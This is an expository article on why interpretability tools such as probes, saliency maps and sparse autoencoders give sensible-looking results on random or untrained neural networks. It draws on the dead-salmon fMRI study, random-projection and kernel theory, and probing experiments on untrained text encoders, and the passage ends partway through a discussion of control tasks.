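# Interpretable-Looking Structure in Random and Untrained Neural Networks

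## Untrained networks and the tools used to read them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes along the way, what those numbers represent, and which parts of the network matter for a given answer. Researchers usually present their findings as evidence about what a network has learned, but many of their methods also produce sensible-looking results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Judging such results requires some basic vocabulary, a rough idea of the methods, and care about what a comparison with a random network can prove.

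### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, arranged in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the result on. The numbers an internal layer produces for a particular input are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

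Initialization sets a network's weights to random values before training. A network that still has these starting values is called untrained. The standard code for several families of language models draws the entries of the output matrix from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Direction of Ignorance* to imitate freshly initialized versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three families of downloadable language models.

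Training runs examples through the network, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The architecture (how many layers, how wide, how they connect) normally stays fixed. An untrained network and its trained counterpart are therefore the same function with different weights, which makes them easy to compare. Much of this work uses the 16 language models released in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The release includes 154 copies of each model, saved over the course of training, starting with one at initialization. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. It trained on about 300 billion tokens of text between its first copy and its last, and anyone can download both and run the same analysis on each.

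Pythia models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. That vector is the token's embedding. What happens next is easiest to follow in the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that stream and adds its output back in. After two layers, the stream holds

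x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁),

where x₀ is the embedding, x₁ is the stream after one layer, and f₁ and f₂ are the layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the other main kind of layer, the MLP, works on each position separately. The embedding x₀ is still there in the sum. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information persists in the stream unless some layer actively deletes it, and layers with random weights have no particular tendency to do that.

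An untrained language model's output is useless. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) tested a small transformer at its first training checkpoint on the prompt "They … to the", with 71 different verbs in the gap. The model spread its probability almost evenly over a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and the verb made practically no difference. Training then adds regularities in a fairly consistent order. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that predictions first follow the frequencies of single words and later those of increasingly long word sequences.

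Researchers can also create a re-randomized network by replacing a trained network's weights with random values that keep the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used both re-randomized and freshly initialized networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The difference matters because training can change the overall size of the weights, and some measurements may respond to size alone.

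### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen network's activations. To look for grammar, for example, the researcher feeds in sentences with each word labeled by part of speech, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations hold information about parts of speech in a form that a simple classifier can use. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls probing a dominant approach to studying what linguistic knowledge a language model's internal states encode.

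A saliency map colours each part of an input according to the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel or token changed slightly. A map that highlights the dog's outline in a photograph labelled "dog" can look like evidence that the network based its answer on the dog.

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network trained to reconstruct the activations of another, much more complex network. Its one hidden layer is far wider than the activation vectors, but only a few of the hidden units, or latents, may be active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognizable thing, such as legal language or the names of rivers. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model writes a description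 of each one from passages where it is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts where else the latent is active.

The most ambitious methods look for a mechanism. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out some behaviour, and researchers test it by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. Other methods start from an algorithm and search for it in the network. For example, an algorithm for a + b + c might first compute a + b. The researcher fits an alignment map, a learned function that identifies the part of the activations supposed to represent a + b. The researcher then runs the network on 1 + 2 + 5, but replaces that part with its value from a run on 4 + 4 + 3. If the proposal is right, the network should output 8 + 5 = 13. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such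 swaps that give the result the algorithm predicts.

### The dead salmon

The standard comparison comes from functional MRI, a brain imaging method that tracks changes in blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity. The scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate statistical test on each.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal in every voxel while a photograph was showing with the signal during rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, 16 of 8,064 voxels counted as active, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the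 brain cavity. The later journal version by Bennett and colleagues also reports a smaller active region in the spinal column. (The poster gives the number of photographs as 15 and the journal paper as 48. Nothing hangs on it.)

At a threshold of 0.001, a test on pure noise gives a false positive one time in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should give about eight. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9%. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. When the researchers applied either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, every active voxel disappeared, even at a very lenient threshold of 0.25. Bennett and colleagues were criticizing a common omission. In the five journals they checked for 2008, only 60% to 75% of the relevant studies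 had made such a correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied the salmon story to neural networks. (It describes the salmon's voxels as predictive of emotional situations, which is slightly inaccurate, since the test compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another.) It uses "dead salmon" narrowly, for cases where a complete analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. This part of the analogy holds up well. The fish could not have been judging emotions and a random network cannot have learned grammar, so in both cases a positive finding is informative about the analysis.

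The salmon's activity was noise, and a second scan would probably have picked out other voxels. Some network results have the same fault. In one demonstration, *The Dead Salmons* correlated many internal components of a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model from Google, with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations passed p < 0.05, but according to the paper, a standard correction should remove them. The paper treats this as the easy case. In the harder and more common case, the effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

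Part-of-speech probes show how that can happen. Even a random embedding table gives each word its own vector, which stays the same every time the word appears. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe that learns to recognize its vector will label it correctly, and the same is true for thousands of other words. The resulting accuracy is real, although training did not produce it. It will recur with new random weights and new test sentences, and it will survive correction for multiple comparisons. Every activation in a random network is a function of the input text or image, whereas the photographs had no relevant effect on the salmon's tissue.

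### What a random network can rule out

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism of interest, which researchers analyse with the same method to see what comes out when there is nothing to find. One way to see the point of it is through Bayes' rule. Suppose a method gives result R on a trained network. The odds that training built the proposed mechanism should then go up by the factor

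P(R | training built it) / P(R | training did not build it).

A high probe accuracy or a neat set of latents may be likely if a network has learned the structure in question. Whether it is evidence of learning also depends on how likely the same result is without learning, which is easy to leave unmeasured. Random networks can be used to estimate that probability. If they produce the result just as often, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the result alone is no evidence of learning.

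Similar scores on random and trained networks do not show that the trained network lacks learned features. Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders can score similarly on random and trained transformers, explicitly avoid that conclusion, since the scores may not capture the difference. *The Dead Salmons* makes the same point about its own part-of-speech experiment, where only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random versions of the model. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the embeddings and is still present after passing through random layers.

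Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network performs a basic kind of computation, preserving or even amplifying the sparse structure of its inputs, and that a sparse autoencoder might be describing this computation faithfully. A random network is therefore a null model only for certain claims. The claim that activations contain information about parts of speech can be true of trained and random networks alike. Comparing the two challenges the stronger claim that the trained network learned to work out parts of speech. Much of the trouble comes from treating evidence for the weaker claim as evidence for the stronger one.

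The useful measure is how much higher a method scores on a trained network than on a random one. Suppose a probe scores 85% on a trained network and 75% on a random one, where guessing would give 50%. Its score on the trained network is 35 points above chance but only 10 points above its score on the random one. A small difference doesn't rule out a large internal change, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways. A large difference shows that training changed something the method detects, but doesn't prove that the method has described the change correctly.

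### Four places structure can come from

When a random network produces an impressive result, the next question is where the structure came from. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list this among the open problems of their field. They ask which structures are surface patterns in the input data, which reveal how the model processes that data, and which are in the minds of the researchers. For random networks, it helps to split the second category into architecture and training, because a network processes its input even before training. The possible sources are then the input data, the architecture, training, and the analysis tool, including whoever reads its output.

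Interpretable-looking structure can come from the input data, the architecture or the tool used to read the network. In language, words repeat, most of them are rare, and a word's identity reveals a lot about its grammar, topic and tone. A network that merely passes this information along will appear to have learned it. The architecture determines what gets passed along. The residual stream carries the embedding forward whatever the weights are, and a convolutional network, the classic design for images, processes neighbouring pixels together even before training. A probe learns from its labelled examples even if the network has learned nothing, and a language model asked to describe a latent will generally produce a description. These sources also combine. The part-of-speech probe needs text in which words predict their tags, layers that keep the words distinguishable, and a classifier that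 can learn which vector goes with which tag.

Comparison with untrained networks sometimes shows that a structure does come from training. Liu and colleagues looked for a single direction in a language model's output matrix that encodes how common each token is. They fitted the direction by linear regression and scored the fit on a scale where 1 is no better than treating all tokens as equally common and 0 is exact. In untrained Pythia models the score was close to 1. It fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred training steps, and nearly to 0 within a few thousand. Larger models scored slightly better before any training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their wider matrices giving the regression more independent coordinates to fit with. The rest of the drop below 1 comes from training.

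## Why random layers preserve the information in their input

Probes can succeed at the bottom of an untrained network because even a random embedding table gives each word a fixed vector. Explaining why they can also succeed in higher layers, after the vectors have passed through random weights, takes a little mathematics, most of it older than language models.

### Random projections

The simplest random layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random numbers and stops there. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a map of this kind can take a set of points into far fewer dimensions and keep the distance between every pair nearly the same. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with explicit constants. For n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, such a map into k dimensions exists whenever

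k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

where "nearly the same" means that every squared distance changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The number of dimensions the points started with doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of points appears only through its logarithm.

Suppose a model has 50,000 token vectors and ε is 0.3. The logarithm of 50,000 is about 10.82 and the denominator is 0.045 − 0.009 = 0.036, so k has to be at least 4 × 10.82 / 0.036, or about 1,200. That many random dimensions can keep the squared distances of all 1.25 billion pairs within 30%, so the distances themselves are at most 16% too short or 14% too long. A tolerance of 10% for the squared distances would take about 9,300 dimensions. With the 4,096 dimensions of the larger Pythia model, the tolerance is about 15%, and with the 768 of the standard BERT model, it is about 39%.

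The proof uses the fact that projecting a fixed vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace has the same effect on its length as projecting a random vector onto its first k coordinates. The squared length of a random vector in d dimensions is spread evenly over its coordinates, so the first k account for a share close to k/d, and large deviations are exponentially unlikely. With k set by the formula, the distance between a given pair of points changes by more than the tolerance with probability at most 2/n². Summing over all pairs guarantees only that a single random projection keeps every distance within the tolerance with probability at least 1/n.

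The proof guarantees only a 1 in 50,000 chance of success because it uses the smallest k for which it works. A network initialized once needs better odds, and more dimensions provide them. With 50% more, about 1,800, the same inequality puts the chance of even one bad pair below 1 in 50,000. The tolerance also describes the worst of the 1.25 billion pairs, while a typical pair in 1,200 dimensions is off by around 4%.

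The matrix doesn't have to be an exact projection either. As Dasgupta and Gupta explain, other proofs fill it with independent normal random numbers, which is how programmers commonly initialize a layer. A carefully designed matrix wouldn't do much better in the worst case. In *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, Larsen and Nelson construct sets of points for which every linear map, random or not, needs on the order of ln n / ε² dimensions (or n, if that is smaller).

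Under the lemma, a random layer preserves whatever geometry its input has, which for words may be very little. Before the embedding, a token is an entry in a list, equally far from all the others. A random embedding table leaves these distances roughly equal, so "cat" is about as far from "dog" as it is from "of". The table therefore keeps tokens distinct but adds no information about their meaning. Similar photographs, however, already have similar pixel values, and a random layer preserves that similarity.

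### How much a linear probe can fit

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, a hyperplane. There are 2ᴺ ways to give N points one of two labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out how many of these a hyperplane through the origin can reproduce in d dimensions. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent, the number is

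C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) derives this formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the first N points that a hyperplane can reproduce becomes two if a hyperplane can reproduce it while passing exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Otherwise, the new point can take only one label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, d−1) labellings double, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

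The proportion of labellings that a linear readout can fit is always half at N = 2d, and in high dimensions it falls sharply around that point. In 768 dimensions, a linear readout can fit every labelling of up to 768 points, about 99.99% of the labellings of 1,400 points, half of those of 1,536, and fewer than one in 10,000 of those of 1,700. Cover therefore proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

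For a probe on word vectors, the number of points is the number of distinct words, however long the text. Suppose the training text has 100,000 running words but only 1,200 word types. At the embedding layer the probe gets only 1,200 different points, each repeated many times. That is comfortably below 1,536, so the probe could fit almost any two-way labelling of those words, even one chosen by coin toss for each word. New text will mostly contain the same words, so the probe will label them correctly and seem to have generalized when it has only memorized a label for each word. Real corpora have far more word types, but a few hundred common words make up more than half of ordinary English text, so a probe that has memorized only those can already label much of the text correctly.

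Cover also asked when the labels of the training points determine the label of a new point, such as a word that wasn't in the probe's training set. With random labels and a large d, nearly every new point stays ambiguous until the training set passes 2d points, and by his formula about a third are still ambiguous at 4d. He noted that the calculation ignores two things that help in practice. Points in the same category tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between categories. Trained embeddings cluster in this way, with nouns near other nouns, but random embeddings don't, so a probe on a random table should do no better than guessing on unseen words.

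The count also applies when the d numbers are fixed nonlinear functions of the input, as long as the probe combines them linearly. The outputs of a random layer with a nonlinear step are one example. Making the layer wider raises d, so the probe can fit more labellings of the same inputs.

### Random features and kernels

A readout from a random nonlinear layer can fit training labels more easily than it can predict well on new inputs. How well it predicts depends on which inputs the layer maps to similar outputs. This similarity can be described precisely with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods predict the label of a new input from the training labels, weighted by similarity, which lets them learn curved boundaries. However, they have to compare each new input with many stored examples.

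In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht avoided these comparisons by using a random transformation z for which the inner product of z(x) and z(y) is approximately k(x, y). They then trained an ordinary linear model on the transformed inputs. In one version, each feature projects the input onto a random direction and takes the sine and cosine of the projection. When averaged over D random directions, the inner product differs from k(x, y) by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2).

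The approximation was good enough to compete with exact kernel machines on a census dataset with 32,000 training examples. 500 of these random features gave an error of 14.9% after nine seconds of computation, while the exact method gave 15.1% after seven minutes. On a forest-cover dataset, 5,000 random features gave an error of 11.6%, against 2.2% for the exact method, but a different random transformation, based on randomly placed grids, matched the 2.2%. Random features build in assumptions about which inputs should count as similar, and they work well when those assumptions suit the task.

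Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, gives an error bound that is useful for thinking about probes. With m training examples and K random features, the trained readout does worse than the best function in a certain class by at most an amount proportional to

1/√m + 1/√K.

The class contains functions that can be built without putting a large weight on any feature that the random draw is unlikely to produce. A property that depends on one specific combination of inputs falls outside the class, because a random layer of reasonable width probably won't contain a suitable unit. In the experiments, random features needed more units than a method that chose each unit carefully, but they reached almost the same accuracy and were ten to a thousand times faster.

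Engineers had been using this idea for some time. An echo state network is a random recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and the engineer trains only a linear readout of its state. People have used such networks to predict time series, and the general approach is called reservoir computing. An extreme learning machine uses a single random layer without feedback and fits the readout by least squares. People who use these methods don't expect a good readout to require that the random part has learned anything. A probe on an untrained encoder has the same setup, a trained readout on a fixed random network.

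### Similarity grows with depth

Most modern networks use some variant of ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the kernel of a very wide random ReLU layer. If θ is the angle between inputs x and y, then

k(x, y) = (1/π) ‖x‖ ‖y‖ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

This function is called an arc-cosine kernel. With suitably scaled weights, the layer preserves the length of each vector, so dividing the kernel by ‖x‖ ‖y‖ gives the cosine of the new angle, (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the cosine rises from 0.50 to (0.866 + 1.047)/π, or about 0.61. Applying the formula again gives 0.68 after the second layer. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) derives the same rule for every layer of a deep ReLU network at initialization.

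| Random ReLU layers | Cosine starts at 0.00 | Starts at 0.50 | Starts at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Pairs that were more alike at the start stay more alike through all ten layers, but the gap between the first and last columns shrinks from 0.90 to about 0.08. In an infinitely wide network with perfect arithmetic, a probe could magnify the remaining gaps. Real layers have a limited number of units, so every cosine has some random error, and that error doesn't shrink along with the gaps.

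A 2021 tutorial, *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*, describes random ReLU layers as preserving both distances and angles. This is roughly true for inputs that are close together, but a single layer reduces the angle between perpendicular inputs from 90 to about 71 degrees. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, found that one random convolutional ReLU layer leaves the geometry of natural images essentially intact, but pulls correlated random noise inputs closer together, as a fully connected layer does.

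How fast inputs converge also depends on the variance of the random weights and biases. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes two regimes for very wide networks. In the ordered phase, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 exponentially fast with depth. In the chaotic phase, it settles below 1, and nearly identical inputs become less similar. At the boundary, called the edge of chaos, the correlation still approaches 1 but more slowly, so information about the input survives through more layers. The ReLU network in the table sits on this boundary. Limited width moves the boundary. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) reports that a network 64 units wide, with its variances set exactly at the edge predicted by infinite-width theory, still shrinks the distance between two inputs by a factor of 14 over a hundred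 layers. Those tests did not include skip connections or normalization, which practical ReLU networks rely on.

Skip connections, also called residual connections, produce a transformer's residual stream. Suppose the output of a random layer has a tenth of the squared length of the stream. In a wide network, that output will be almost perpendicular to the stream, so the new cosine between two inputs is a weighted average of the old cosine and the one the layer would have produced alone. Starting from 0.50, that is (0.50 + 0.1 × 0.61)/1.1, or 0.51. Twelve such layers bring it to 0.60, slightly less than one plain ReLU layer does. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) shows more generally that in random residual networks with the tanh nonlinearity, the similarity of two inputs approaches its final value at a polynomial rate, which is slower than the exponential rate of plain tanh networks.

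The figure of a tenth is an assumption, and how realistic it is depends partly on normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length. In many transformers, each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so its output stays roughly the same size as the stream gets longer. Each later layer therefore changes the stream's direction less. But if the embeddings start out very small compared with the layer outputs, the first few outputs will be much larger than the embeddings they are added to, and the early part of the network will behave more like a plain one.

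Some kinds of normalization also subtract the average of a vector's entries, and their effect then depends on where they are placed. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they share a positive average, which alone accounts for the 0.32 in the first row of the table. Subtracting the average directly after a wide ReLU layer would remove this shared part, and a cosine of 0.50 would fall to about 0.43. In a transformer, another random matrix usually sits between the ReLU and the normalization. It maps the shared part to an arbitrary direction, so subtracting the average barely changes it.

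### Stored information and readable information

Two states can become very similar, but they will almost never be identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a transformer language model with random initial weights is injective, meaning that it gives different prompts different final vectors.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function h of the weights. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a draw from a normal or uniform distribution has probability zero of landing in. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ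 in the last token, one can switch off the layers and let the embeddings separate them. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that the result still holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

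The theorem requires a smooth activation function such as GELU, which rules out ReLU with its corner at zero, and it assumes exact real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that actual models compute with finite precision. (Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use injectivity at initialization, under the same idealization, to support a theorem about aligning algorithms with networks.)

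Injectivity guarantees only that the distance between the states for two different inputs is above zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches an extension of this guarantee from internal states to output probabilities. In exact arithmetic, the untrained transformer in *Exemplars in Disguise* would therefore almost certainly give a different output for each of the 71 verbs, but the differences would have little practical use.

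Recovering the information can also require much more than a linear probe. Nikolaou and colleagues recover whole prompts from internal states with an algorithm that has access to all the weights. It tries candidate tokens in the first position until the resulting state matches the observed one, then does the same for each later position. This works because different prompts produce different states, which doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could detect any interesting property of the prompt.

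Even when inputs are all distinct, a linear boundary may be unable to separate them by a given property. Suppose the input is two bits and the property is whether they are equal. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, which is equivalent to adding a dimension, Cover's formula shows that it can produce C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of the four inputs. The two missing ones are "equal" and "unequal". A reasonably wide random ReLU layer makes them separable, because some of its units will respond to particular combinations of the two bits.

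A random ReLU layer won't solve the same problem for twenty bits, where the property is whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping one bit always changes the answer, but it barely changes the input. With bits written as +1 and −1, the original and flipped inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.90, which becomes 0.91 after the layer. A readout that predicts from similar examples will fail because the nearest ones all have the wrong label. The network keeps every input distinct, so its state fully determines the answer, but a linear probe trained on a modest sample will still do no better than chance.

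### What to expect from probes on untrained networks

If this theory is a good guide, probes on untrained networks should improve as the network gets wider and as the probe gets more training data. The kitchen-sinks bound suggests that both gains diminish, since halving its width term takes four times as many units and halving its data term takes four times as many examples. Results should also vary little across random initializations, because wide layers all approximate the same kernel. A small spread across seeds is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

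Accuracy should fall with depth, slowly in networks with residual connections and faster in plain ones. It may change little over many layers. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) used the untrained layers of a residual network to classify small photographs. Accuracy stayed between 36% and 40% until the last layer measured, where it was 24% (guessing would give 10%). A steady rise with depth would be hard to explain by random layers preserving information, and would suggest that training was responsible.

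A probe's accuracy should depend mostly on the type of property it predicts. Probes should do well on properties determined by which words are present or by the rough appearance of an image, especially when the words appeared in the probe's training data. They should do badly when a small change to the input reverses the answer, such as when swapping two nouns changes which one is the grammatical subject.

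## Probes that succeed on untrained text encoders

Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups trained probes on text encoders with random weights. These probes often scored only a few points lower than probes on trained encoders. The results mostly fit the theory of random features, and they started an argument about what a probe's accuracy measures.

### How a probe gets its score

To probe an encoder for the tense of a sentence's main verb, a researcher trains a classifier on the encoder's representations of one set of labelled sentences, tunes its settings on a second set, and reports its accuracy on a third.

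In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks of this kind, each with 100,000 training sentences. Some test surface properties, such as the sentence's length or which of 1,000 words it contains. Others test grammar or meaning, such as whether two adjacent words have been swapped.

The study probed both trained and untrained encoders. The best untrained one was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. It produces a vector at each word, and each entry of the sentence vector is the largest value of that entry across all the word vectors. The LSTM's weights were random, but its inputs were fastText word vectors, which were trained on a large amount of text.

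| Task (accuracy, %) | Most common class | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained on translation | Trained on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words appears | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 87.3 |
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 80.7 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
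| Adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 66.8 |

The last column is for an LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The untrained LSTM scored higher on all ten tasks, even though this kind of training gave the best results on practical applications. Training on English–French translation improved results on grammar but lowered the score for identifying words by 30 points.

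An encoder may need to do very little for a probe to succeed on the tense task. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe couldn't memorize a tense for each verb. But in 95% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence, and pretrained word vectors already reflect tense. A probe on the average of these vectors reaches 89.1% accuracy, and neither random nor trained layers add much to that.

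An average can't reveal swapped words, because word order doesn't affect it. The untrained LSTM still detected them 70.6% of the time. Its random recurrent weights make each state depend on word order, so this part of its score comes from the architecture. Other architectures did less well. An untrained eight-layer convolutional encoder scored only 17.1% on identifying words and did worse than averaging on six of the ten tasks.

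### Random word vectors and smaller training sets

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared a two-layer LSTM whose weights were all random, including the word vectors, with LSTMs trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks. Their probes, which had 1,000 hidden units, predicted either each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag (1,327 tags), which describes how the word can combine with its neighbours. The baseline was a lookup table that gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

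The table gives results for the first LSTM layer. The trained model is a bidirectional language model that had seen 63 million sentences.

| Task and share of probe training data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
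| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

A probe on the random word vectors below the LSTM got 90.2% on parts of speech when trained on all the data, almost the same as the lookup table. It had evidently learned a tag for each word. The random LSTM layer mixes in the neighbouring words, so a probe on that layer can also learn tags for combinations of words, which raises its supertag accuracy by 14 points.

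Combinations are rarer than single words, so learning them takes more examples. With only 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the random LSTM layer did worse on parts of speech than the random vectors beneath it (79.1%). The trained model lost only two points, presumably because it already gave similar states to words that behave alike.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from an LSTM state. The untrained LSTM did better than every trained one. If good tagging only required knowing the neighbouring words, the untrained LSTM should also have been the best tagger. It was not, so the trained models must have learned something else that helps with grammar.

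Probes for parts of speech scored 93.7% on the first layer of the untrained LSTM and 90.5% on the second. Earlier work had also found the first layer better than the second in a trained translation encoder, but the untrained result means that this difference may not result from training. Training can also make the information harder for a probe to read, as in the second layer of an encoder trained to predict the next sentence, where the score was only 44.3%.

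### Random encoders in practical use

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how much trained sentence encoders gain over random ones on ten practical tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognizing paraphrases. Their simplest random encoder multiplied each pretrained word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pooled the results over the sentence. The other two were a random LSTM and an echo state network. They trained only a logistic regression classifier on top.

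InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, scored on average 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder for each task. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored on average 0.4 points lower than the best random encoders, although its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage.

Width accounted for some of the random encoders' success. When classifying questions by type, pooling the original 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the random projection to 4,096 dimensions and 90.8% for InferSent. The echo state network reached 92.2% at 24,576 dimensions. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same width.

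They also ran the ten probing tasks. The random projection was best at identifying words, scoring 97.1% against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. It was at chance on detecting swapped words, where the best random encoder scored 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%. This is roughly what one would expect if random encoders mainly preserve which words a sentence contains, with some information about their order.

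Two papers report conflicting scores for untrained LSTMs on detecting whether someone has replaced a noun or verb in a sentence with another. In the earlier paper, Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM scored 73.3%, while averaging word vectors gave 54.2%. They argued that knowing word positions shouldn't help with this task, so they took the gap as a sign that the architecture has built-in biases suited to sentences. But Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7%, and their trained encoders stayed below 55%, so the discrepancy probably comes from the set-up. One possible cause is padding, the blank tokens that bring sentences to equal length, since Wieting and Kiela found that the way an encoder pools over them affects scores. Until someone explains the difference, the 73.3% score is weak evidence for built-in biases.

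### Control tasks change the labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much of a score is due to the probe. Their control task gives each word type a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it for every occurrence. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "the" always a number. A probe can only learn these tags by memorizing them word by word. The best possible accuracy is roughly the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. They then define

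selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, got 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did only 0.1 points better on the real tags, at 97.3%, but 21.6 points better on the random tags, at 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5.

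Reducing the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but left accuracy on the real task at 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

Hewitt and Liang also combined a control task, which changes only the labels, with an untrained baseline, which changes only the network. They used linear probes on ELMo and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

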